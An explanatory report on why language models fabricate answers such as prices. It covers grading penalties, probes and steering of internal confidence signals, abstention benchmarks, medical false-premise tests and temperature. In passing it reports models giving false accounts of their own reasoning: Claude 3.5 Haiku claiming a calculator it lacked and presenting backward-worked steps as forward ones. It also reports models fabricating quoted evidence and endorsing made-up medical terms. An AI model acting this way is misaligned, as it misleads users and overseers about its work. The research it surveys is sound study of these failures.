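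This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but weaker evidence that it explains why chatbots still hallucinate, because nobody has measured how much changing the benchmarks would reduce fabrication. Developers also don't judge models by accuracy alone. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on accuracy, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A company that trains models also has an interest in putting much of the blame on benchmarks that other people built, though anyone can check the grading rules.

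A search tool does not remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy they propose is familiar from human exams, some of which take points off for wrong answers. The examiner chooses a threshold $t$, the confidence above which an answer is worth giving. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right, its average score is

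$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. On average, an answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same answer scores +0.6 on average.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
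|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Penalties for errors are an old idea in machine learning, but graders have usually applied them without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the penalty. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm and a wrong figure for a lift's capacity could do a lot. Stating the penalty lets the model adjust its caution to each question, instead of settling on a general level that will be too high for some questions and too low for others.

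### What follows for an instruction

The instruction "Do not invent prices" sets no confidence threshold. A shop could instead tell its assistant to quote a price only if it is more than 90% sure, because a wrong price costs the shop nine times as much as a right one earns. This is more precise, but it allows an assistant that is 95% sure of a price to state it without a source, which the original wording forbids. The assistant is still fabricating, even if it is right 19 times out of 20. A shop that wants every price to come from its catalogue should put that in the instruction instead.

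A threshold also helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of error and acts on the estimate. Suppose a model rates its answers as 80% likely to be right when only 60% of them are. With a threshold of 0.75, it will follow the instruction exactly by answering, and lose 0.6 points on average each time. Another model might estimate its chances well and answer anyway, because its training rewarded answering over abstaining. A line in the shop's system prompt doesn't change that training. The proposal is mainly for developers, who could choose and train models on questions with stated penalties, and the paper acknowledges that ordinary users rarely state a threshold.

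In their trial, stating the penalty made the four leading models abstain more often, but not enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points per wrong answer, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

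## What measurements inside models show about knowing and not knowing

An assistant can follow a rule against inventing prices and still quote real ones only if its internal computation differs between prices it has and prices it would have to make up. Without that difference, an instruction can only make the assistant more or less likely to decline to answer, whether or not it has the price.

A language model's answers alone don't show whether it has an internal signal that it lacks a fact. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, it may have had no such signal, or it may have had one that didn't affect the answer. Researchers have therefore examined the computations inside models.

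### How researchers find and alter internal signals

A model processes text in layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer changes the list before passing it on. Researchers call these numbers activations or hidden states. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and keeps 2,560 numbers per token.

A single activation rarely corresponds to anything recognisable, so researchers look for weighted combinations of activations, called directions. Suppose a token had only two activations, 2 and 1, and the direction for "unfamiliar name" had weights 0.6 and 0.8. The token's score on that direction would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

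The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on many questions about real things and many about invented ones, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. Another way is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the activations, such as whether the answer will be correct. A third is to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features and work out afterwards what each one responds to.

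All of this shows only that the activations contain some information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers add the direction to the activations while the model is running:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets how much of the direction is added. In the example, adding the direction three times raises the score from 2 to 5. If adding the direction changes the model's answers and adding random directions doesn't, the direction has a causal effect. This technique is called steering.

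### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders on Google's small Gemma 2 models. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the model complete facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. They then compared how often each autoencoder feature was active on known and unknown names.

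Some features were active almost exclusively on known names, and others almost exclusively on unknown names. The best ones, in the middle layers, worked for all four kinds of name. One known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and one unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

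The researchers then tested steering on the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, using 100 questions about unknown names. The model declined some of them without steering and nearly all of them when the researchers added the unknown-name feature, which also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

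This is fairly good evidence that the signal affects abstention, at least in a small model. But the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B, and the pushes were large, about twice the overall size of the activations. A direction that has an effect at that strength may have little effect in normal use.

The features came from the base model, before any chat training, yet they affected how the chat model declined. Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training reuses a signal produced in pretraining. If so, the model can already tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones after pretraining, and an instruction could make use of that ability.

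### A default towards declining

Anthropic's researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Using a method from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, they replaced part of the model with a more readable component trained to imitate it, then traced which features strengthen or weaken others.

One example was Michael Batkin, a name the model had no information about. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In the chat format, it produced an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him. The chat format seemed to switch on a group of "can't answer" features, and the unfamiliar name strengthened them. When the name was Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

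When the researchers boosted the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers believe they have found only part of the mechanism.

The model's default of declining can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined. It also declined without any intervention when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.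 This suggests one reason models invent citations, which the statistical theory explains poorly. However, the evidence is a single case in one model.

If the shop's filter comes from a well-known brand, the brand name could activate the known-name features and weaken the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model has never been given the price. The assistant might then be more likely to invent a price for a famous filter than for an obscure one. An instruction that increases abstention for unfamiliar products would help least with well-known products, which are the ones customers ask about more often.

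A model might or might not register a request for a nonexistent copper version as unfamiliar. "20 Angry Men" registered as unfamiliar despite its resemblance to a famous title, so an odd product name might too. But "the copper one" contains no unusual name. These are predictions, because neither group tested prices or gave the model a product page. The features they found concern what a model can recall from training, whereas the shop's assistant also has to detect that a document it has been given lacks a price.

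Being partway through a sentence can also delay a refusal. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku received a disguised request for bomb-making instructions, began to comply, and refused only when it started a new sentence. The researchers found that the model's tendency to finish a grammatical sentence had delayed the refusal. If declining to state a price works similarly, an assistant that has written "The filter costs £" may not get another good chance to correct itself until after it has given a number.

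### Predicting errors from hidden states

A familiar name is only a rough guide to whether an answer is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict correctness directly. They had four open models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families answer questions from ten datasets in their own words, then marked each answer right or wrong, leaving out refusals.

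The table gives the results for the two chat-style models on trivia questions, Winobias (which tests whether a model links pronouns to the right person) and mathematics. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would get 0.50 and a perfect detector 1.00.

| Model and questions | Best score from token probabilities | Probe at the end of the question | Probe at the answer itself |
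|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trivia | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, trivia | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3, Winobias | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The probes worked best at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The signal at the end of the question is weaker but matters more for abstention, because by the time the model has written "24", it has already stated the price. Software that reads the activations could still hold the message back, but the shop would need access to the model's internals, which commercial services generally don't give.

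The probe beat Llama's token probabilities by only 0.04 on trivia, the closest of the three to a price question. A probe trained on one dataset rarely beat token probabilities on another unless the two required similar skills, such as recalling facts. A shop could not assume that a probe trained on trivia would catch invented prices.

Orgad and colleagues also had each model answer every trivia question 30 times and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Probes were good at identifying questions on which a model gave more than ten different answers (AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at identifying those on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). Kalai's birthday looks like a question of the first kind, and an outdated filter price that appeared on fifty pages of the training text would probably be of the second.

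In another test, the researchers used a probe to choose the best of the 30 answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave one wrong answer but occasionally the right one. A probe can therefore identify the right answer from the activations even when the model usually writes a different one. This method helps little with the unlisted filter, because all 30 prices would be invented.

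### Errors made with high certainty

An instruction that works by making the model abstain when it is uncertain will not prevent errors the model makes with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models.

Researchers first selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, once with the most probable tokens and five times with some randomness. They then put the same questions in two new settings. In one, a child asked for help with a school project. In the other, two students were preparing for a test, and the text contained deliberate spelling mistakes and said it was better to guess than not to answer. The model now answered some of the questions wrongly, even though it had answered them all correctly before.

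The researchers measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token, and chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still scored above the cut-off. Chat training made these confident errors worse. In the child setting, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chat version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

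Chance doesn't explain these errors well. In the chat version of Mistral, the high-certainty trivia errors from the two settings overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size.

The 10% to 40% is a share of errors, not of all answers, and every error concerned a fact the model could otherwise recall. Simhi and colleagues left out cases in which a model is certain but never knew the right answer, which are closer to an invented price. *HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations by whether the model knows the right answer and whether it is certain, which gives four kinds. A threshold on certainty can catch the two uncertain kinds, but it would miss a price that the model invents with high certainty.

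### What an instruction to abstain changes

Probes can find signals that have no effect on the answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence when deciding to abstain. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, corrected for overconfidence. Then they asked the same questions with an added option to abstain and an instruction to be careful.

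GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and more often when its earlier confidence had been low. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did, but still only loosely, with a pseudo-R² of about 0.11, where 1 is a perfect fit. So the model used its confidence when abstaining, but did not apply a strict cut-off.

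To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B's activations toward high or low confidence. The pushes were at most about 6% of the size of the activations. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push toward high confidence.

Moving from the confident extreme to the cautious one removed about 29 wrong answers and about 30 right ones per 100 questions. At the confident extreme, Gemma answered 93% of the questions and got 53.7% of those right. At the cautious extreme, it answered 33.5% and got 59.2% of those right. The researchers built the direction from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, which may partly explain the loss of right answers. The direction may contain a general preference for abstaining as well as information about which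 answers are doubtful.

Other work also suggests that a model can become more likely to decline questions without getting better at detecting what it doesn't know. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of questions that differed in one detail, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel. From 64 pairs they calculated a direction for missing knowledge in Qwen3-4B, and they did the same for ambiguous questions and harmful requests. In some middle layers, adding the missing-knowledge direction made the model abstain more often on invented subjects, but also on questions it could answer. Each of the three directions also affected the other two kinds of abstention, so they seem to share a component that makes the model more likely to decline, whatever the reason.

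An instruction that acts mainly on this shared component would work like the blunt one in the filter example, which stopped most inventions but also withheld the price when it was on the page. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes what looks like such a case. The researchers added an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions that models had enough information to answer. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, but a separate program could still extract the right answer from the models' written reasoning almost as often as before. Its failure rate rose only from 34.4% to 37.0%. The researchers conclude that the option triggers a change in the later layers that overrides an answer the model has already reached.

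*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) reports a similar result for a written instruction. The prompt told a Llama model to return "UNKNOWN" if it could not determine the value. When the researchers blocked one route by which the model could use a label in its context, it tended to abstain. When they deleted the instruction and kept the route blocked, the model gave the right label in all 240 cases. Deleting the sentence also shifted the position of everything after it, so the instruction's meaning may not be the only cause. Even so, the label was still recoverable when the model abstained.

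Whether an instruction to abstain works also depends on its wording. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the wording they used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They tried 20 paraphrases with a threshold of 100%, and 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80%. Rewording the instruction gave Gemma no new facts, so it changed how Gemma responded to the uncertainty it already had.

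### Whether a model can report where an answer came from

A shop might try to avoid these problems by having the assistant state where it found each price. That works only if the statement reflects how the model produced the number. Anthropic's researchers compared the reasoning Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out with the computation they could trace. The two matched when the model worked out the square root of 0.64. But when a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation, though their method could have missed one.

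In another version, the user suggested an answer to the cosine problem. The model worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate value that would produce it, but wrote out its steps as if it had calculated forwards.

Asking the model whether it has the information is not much safer. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew various people, films, songs and cities. It leaned towards "yes" even for names it had got every fact wrong about. Steering with the unknown-name feature made "yes" less likely for known names, so the internal signal somewhat affects what the model says it knows, but not enough to overcome the bias towards "yes".

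An assistant that has invented a price of £24 could therefore add that the price comes from the product page. The shop can check this without looking inside the model, by searching for £24 in the text the model received.

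## Experiments with instructions not to invent

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai ran much the same comparison that the filter shop needs. They asked language models the same questions with and without a cautionary instruction and counted how often the models accepted something false. The questions were about patients, which limits what a shop can conclude from the results.

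### Made-up medical terms

For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 cases about imaginary patients and had physicians check them. Each case contained one made-up laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Examples in HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* (2025) include a test called "serum neurostatin", the "cardiac spiral sign" and Casper-Lew Syndrome. Six models each received all 300 cases under each of three conditions (standard settings, a cautionary prompt, and a temperature of zero), producing 5,400 outputs in total.

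This is a false-premise test, so its results are not fabrication rates in the sense used for the filter. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), an answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the made-up detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or left it out. One chatbot failed by describing the made-up Casper-Lew Syndrome as a rare neurological condition with symptoms such as fever, neck stiffness and headaches.

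The caution was a one-line reminder that the information given to the model might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. The researchers, quoted by HealthDay, said the prompt told the model to use only "clinically validated information" and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating.

The caution reduced the six models' average hallucination rate from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best performer under standard settings, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. Short versions of the cases led to slightly more hallucinations than long versions with the same medical content.

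Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, said that the reminder cut errors "nearly in half", but the average error rate fell by a third, though GPT-4o's fell by 57%. The combined rate for the other five models fell from about 69% to about 48%, so even with the reminder they accepted the made-up detail about half the time.

The group then repeated the test on a newer model, GPT-5. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, a preprint mostly about whether GPT-5 treats patients differently according to their social group, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that it adopted or elaborated on the made-up detail in 65% of runs, a higher rate than GPT-4o's. A single mitigation prompt reduced the rate to 7.67%.

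| Model | Standard settings | With a cautionary prompt | Odds of passing multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the first six models | 66% | 44% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | 22 |

The last column is calculated from the other two and can be compared with the filter example, in which the instruction multiplied the odds of "not listed" by 2.2. That invented figure is close to the average effect in the first experiment and far below the effect on GPT-5. If an instruction multiplied the filter assistant's odds by 22, abstention would rise from 15% to about 80%. The assistant would still invent a price for about one customer in five, because it started with a lower rate of abstention than GPT-5 did.

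Instructions not to invent facts can reduce errors, but they don't do so reliably. One prompt removed 88% of GPT-5's errors, but the model still accepted about one made-up detail in thirteen, and the effect varied a lot between models. Without the prompt, GPT-5 did worse than its predecessor, so a business can't assume that a newer model will be more cautious by default. It is unclear why GPT-5 responded so strongly. It may follow instructions more closely than GPT-4o, but a rerun with one model and one prompt can't establish that.

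Neither experiment measured whether caution also led models to doubt real medical details. Every case contained a made-up detail, and the score depended only on how the model handled it. A model that treated every unusual medical term as suspicious would have got a perfect score, but it would be useless to a doctor whose patient really had a rare disease.

### From a made-up term to a missing price

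A customer who asks for the copper version of a plastic filter is asking about something that doesn't exist, much like a doctor who asks about Casper-Lew Syndrome. Asking the price of the ordinary filter is different because the filter exists and the question assumes nothing false.

This could make the missing price harder to handle with an instruction. The made-up medical term is in the text, and a warning that the text may be inaccurate could prompt the model to check for it. Some small models also have internal features that respond to unfamiliar names, which might help them detect the term. An ordinary question about the filter contains no made-up term, and a warning about inaccurate information would not apply because the shop's information is accurate but incomplete.

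The models could also pass the medical cases easily by discussing the rest of the case and never mentioning the made-up test. An assistant can't do this when a customer asks only for one price, because there is nothing else to discuss.

In another respect, the missing price should be easier to handle, because an assistant with the product page in its context can look for the price and find that it isn't there, whereas a model has no list of every real syndrome to check a name against. The medical problem also extends beyond made-up words. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a later study of nine models and more than a million prompts, which found that models can repeat false medical claims when these appear in realistic hospital notes or in health discussions on social media. The nearest equivalent for the shop is a customer who says that the website offered the filter for £15.

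These arguments conflict, but some direct evidence suggests that the two kinds of question produce different rates. Without any special instruction, Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B declined or corrected 53% of questions with a false premise. It declined 69% of questions whose context lacked a necessary detail and 79% of questions whose answer nobody knows. A shop that estimated its error rate from a false-premise test could therefore get a very inaccurate figure.

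### Questions with no available answer

The Llama figures come from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a much broader test than the medical ones. The researchers, who work at Meta, gathered 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed in answerable ones, and tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. They counted an answer as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, asked for clarification, pointed out a false assumption or added suitable caveats.

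Some of the questions closely resemble the filter case. In one, the model gets a passage about annual events at the University of Chicago, including one in January and one in May, and has to use only that passage to answer what the university holds every February. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly answered that the passage mentions no February event.

Other models did worse on similar questions. In one example from a dataset about stereotypes, the text states only that a college counselor was advising Betty and James, and the question is which of them wants to study science or engineering. OLMo 7B, a small open model, answered Betty and quoted a sentence that was not in the text as evidence. A shop's assistant that failed in this way would invent both a price and the line of the price list it cited as the source.

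The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. The table shows this share beside accuracy on answerable questions, both averaged over the datasets and measured with the models' ordinary instructions.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
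| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 81% | 46% |
| s1.1 32B | 80% | 43% |

Even the model that abstained most often answered about three in ten of the questions it should have declined. Model size made little difference. The largest Llama is about 50 times bigger than the smallest but abstained only two percentage points more often. Results varied widely by type of question. Some models declined nearly all the questions about the future and unsolved problems, but abstention was close to zero on a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all information about the patient.

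Ordinary post-training may handle the shop's problem badly. Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models. The early stages of post-training mostly increased abstention, but they reduced it for questions whose context lacked a key detail. The researchers suggest that the training data may have contained few such questions.

They also tested a long system prompt that asked for abstention. Its most relevant instruction was to respond "I don't know" instead of guessing when there was too little evidence for a definite answer. Two other instructions were to question users who made incorrect assumptions and to choose from a list of options only if the model had enough information.

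The prompt increased abstention in both ordinary models and models trained to reason at length. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, did not fall significantly, and models answered answerable questions about as often as before. This is encouraging for a shop, because the blunt instruction in the filter example stopped most inventions but also made the model withhold the real price. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. They may be right, but a shop that wants fewer invented prices would probably accept the improvement whatever its cause.

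The size of the measured improvement depends partly on the grader, Llama 3.1 8B, which classified each answer as an abstention or not. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time and detected 83% of the abstentions. Telling models to write "I don't know" could make their abstentions easier to detect, so some of the measured gain may come from better detection rather than more abstentions. The grader's input also included a label showing whether the model should have abstained, which could have influenced its classifications.

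### Telling a model how sure to be

An instruction can also state a confidence threshold or the number of points deducted for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues found that stated penalties made the four leading models they tested more cautious, but not cautious enough. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's response to a threshold depended heavily on the wording. A shop that writes "only answer if you are 90% sure" therefore can't assume that the assistant will apply a cut-off close to 90%.

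On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini normally abstained on 63% of the questions, but it nearly stopped abstaining when told that only correct answers would earn credit. If it had stopped completely, it would have given about 6 more correct answers and about 57 more wrong ones per 100 questions.

GPT-5-mini's usual caution therefore lost one correct answer for roughly every ten wrong ones it avoided, which is worthwhile as long as a wrong answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good. Kumaran and colleagues got a much worse trade-off when they steered Gemma's activations towards caution, which removed about as many correct answers as wrong ones.

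The difference may come mostly from how many correct answers each model had to lose, rather than from the method. SimpleQA is hard, and most of the answers GPT-5-mini withheld would have been wrong. Gemma was right more than half the time even at its most confident, so it had many more correct answers to lose. A shop's assistant that is given the catalogue would have even more.

### When abstention costs more than it saves

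Suppose 1,000 customers each ask the shop for a price, and the catalogue lists 950 of those prices. If GPT-5's rates in the medical test also applied to prices, an instruction would reduce the number of invented prices among the other 50 from about 33 to about 4.

If the instruction also made the assistant withhold just 3% of the listed prices, about 29 customers would not get a price that the shop lists, as many as the instruction would save from an invented one. Withholding a real price is probably the less harmful mistake, because a customer who is told "not listed" can phone the shop, while a customer who receives an invented price may place an order. But at 10%, the assistant would withhold 95 real prices to prevent 29 invented ones.

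A benchmark can hide this problem. On a test with equal numbers of listed and unlisted prices, the instruction that makes the model withhold 3% of listed prices would have a precision of about 97%. Among the shop's customers, its precision would be only about 62%, because far more of them ask about listed prices. The reassuring precision in *AbstentionBench* is therefore a reason to try its prompt, but the shop would need to measure how often the prompt makes the model withhold listed prices from its own customers.

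Letting models abstain can hurt their performance a lot, as it did when researchers added an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions that models had enough information to answer. The option came with no guidance on when to choose it. The *AbstentionBench* prompt linked abstention to a lack of evidence, which may be why it did less harm, but the two experiments used different questions, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

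### What weakens a rule

A rule against inventing prices usually appears in a prompt with other instructions, some of which can work against it. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* describes a Mount Sinai experiment from September 2026 that tested reminders against conflicting instructions. In 601 clinical cases, 20 openly available models had to choose between harmful and safe actions, sometimes after being told to do something unsafe. The reminders encouraged the models to check or escalate requests that conflicted with safety.

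Across the whole experiment, the reminder reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved. This reduction of about two-fifths was much smaller than the one the mitigation prompt achieved with GPT-5, but the tasks and models were different, and this experiment concerned obedience rather than fabrication. It shows that models can follow a competing instruction despite a reminder, but it does not show how much more the reminder would have helped without that instruction.

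The study also found that a single test run can mislead. When the researchers ran the same case ten times, all ten answers fell in the same category in 80.4% of the groups. Some of the remaining groups switched between safe and potentially harmful choices. If a shop asks its assistant for an unlisted price once and gets the right reply, that is fairly weak evidence that the assistant will reply correctly the next time.

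#### Helpfulness and the need to fill a field

A general instruction to be helpful may also weaken a rule, but this is closer to conjecture. The *AbstentionBench* prompt ends by telling the model that it is "first and foremost" a helpful assistant, yet abstention still rose. The experiment compared results only with and without the whole prompt, so it can't show whether abstention would have risen further without that sentence.

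There is better evidence that requiring an answer can lead a model to invent something. One *AbstentionBench* question asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground, and offers four speeds. The researchers had removed the part of the problem that gave the other details. The model s1.1, a version of Qwen 2.5 trained to write out its reasoning, wrote that the ladder's length was missing and that the user might have forgotten it. It then tried several lengths, failed to reach any of the four answers convincingly, and chose B.

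A price field that must contain a number puts the shop's assistant in the same position. For s1.1, the researchers' software also added "Final Answer:" after the reasoning, which invites an answer much as a reply that begins "The filter costs £" invites a number. This example doesn't show how much the four options and the added words contributed. The "Unknown" experiment is better evidence that the available options matter.

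#### More reasoning

The two models at the bottom of the *AbstentionBench* table, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, are versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, respectively, with extra training in reasoning. Their accuracy was 3 and 5 percentage points higher than that of the original models, but their abstention was 20 and 28 points lower. Because each reasoning model was built from the model it is compared with, this is fairly strong evidence that the extra training, or the way the researchers ran the reasoning models, caused the drop in abstention.

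The researchers also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning made it more accurate, but it abstained less often on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and did not improve on another. OpenAI's o1 did not show this pattern. Its abstention on science questions was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. Because s1.1 is small and old by now, current reasoning models may not behave like it.

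The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models have an internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this is because training rewarded definite answers, but they did not test this. Software could search the reasoning for doubt, but when their grader took the reasoning into account, it counted more unwarranted abstentions as well as more warranted ones. Models trained to question themselves also express doubt about good answers.

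#### Short answers, long lists and long conversations

Many shops tell their assistants to be brief. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, found with its Phare benchmark (2025) that asking for concise answers made most models less resistant to hallucination, by up to 20%. Giskard's explanation is that correcting a false claim takes more words than going along with it. If so, asking for brevity should do more harm when a customer asks about the nonexistent copper filter than when a price is missing, since "not listed" is as short as "£24". Neither the explanation nor its application to prices has been tested.

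A long system prompt can also contain more rules than a model will follow. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark that asks a model to write a business report containing a list of specified words. When the list had 500 words, even the best model included only 68% of them. Few shops give a model 500 rules, and newer models may do better. Including a word is also a different task from not inventing a fact. The result makes it plausible that having many rules in a prompt weakens a rule about prices, but it doesn't show by how much.

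The evidence that long conversations make invention more likely is weaker still. The UK business owner's unverified story of an 80% discount is consistent with it, but the customer was also bargaining hard, so the cause could have been persistence rather than length. To separate the two, a shop could ask its chatbot for the same unlisted price once after twenty friendly messages about water hardness and once after twenty attempts to negotiate.

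#### Prohibitions and directions

Advice on writing prompts often recommends telling a model what to do instead of what to avoid, for example "If the price is not in the list, say so" instead of "Do not invent prices". These experiments don't test whether that works better, because their prompts mix the two. The medical caution told models to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating, and the *AbstentionBench* prompt told them not to guess and to respond "I don't know".

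In the filter example, subtracting 0.8 from the score of every price gives exactly the same probabilities as adding 0.8 to the score of "not listed", so the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either wording. But the example allows only four answers, and a real assistant can give many others. A prohibition that makes "£24" less likely could make "usually between £20 and £30" more likely, which would be just as invented. The positive wording is worth trying first because it states the answer the shop wants and when to give it.

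## Experiments with lower temperature

Lowering the temperature is common advice for a chatbot that makes things up. Someone on OpenAI's forum suggested it to a user called guerri, whose custom ChatGPT invented prices despite written rules. A lower temperature makes a model's output less random, but this reduces invention only if the answers that become more likely are honest.

### The filter at temperature zero

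With the instruction in place, the filter assistant's scores were 2.5 for £24, 2.3 for "not listed", 2.0 for £19 and 1.8 for £29. At temperature 1, it invents a price 72% of the time. At temperature 0, the software always picks the top answer, which is £24, so the assistant invents a price every time. The instruction then makes no difference, because £24 was also the top answer without it.

If a stronger instruction had raised "not listed" to 3.0, the effect would reverse, and the assistant would invent a price about 56% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0.

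| Temperature | Invented prices with "not listed" at 2.3 | Invented prices with "not listed" at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

With the weaker instruction, halving the temperature makes fabrication very slightly less likely, because some of the probability of £19 and £29 shifts to "not listed". At even lower temperatures, nearly all the probability shifts to £24.

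"Not listed" started at 1.5, so the instruction has to add more than 1.0 to make it the highest-scoring answer. At temperature zero, increasing the amount added from 0.99 to 1.01 takes the instruction from preventing no inventions to preventing all of them. A real shop has many products, and "not listed" will score highest for only some of them. The shop's fabrication rate at temperature zero is the share of unlisted products for which an invented price scores highest, which could be higher or lower than the rate at temperature 1.

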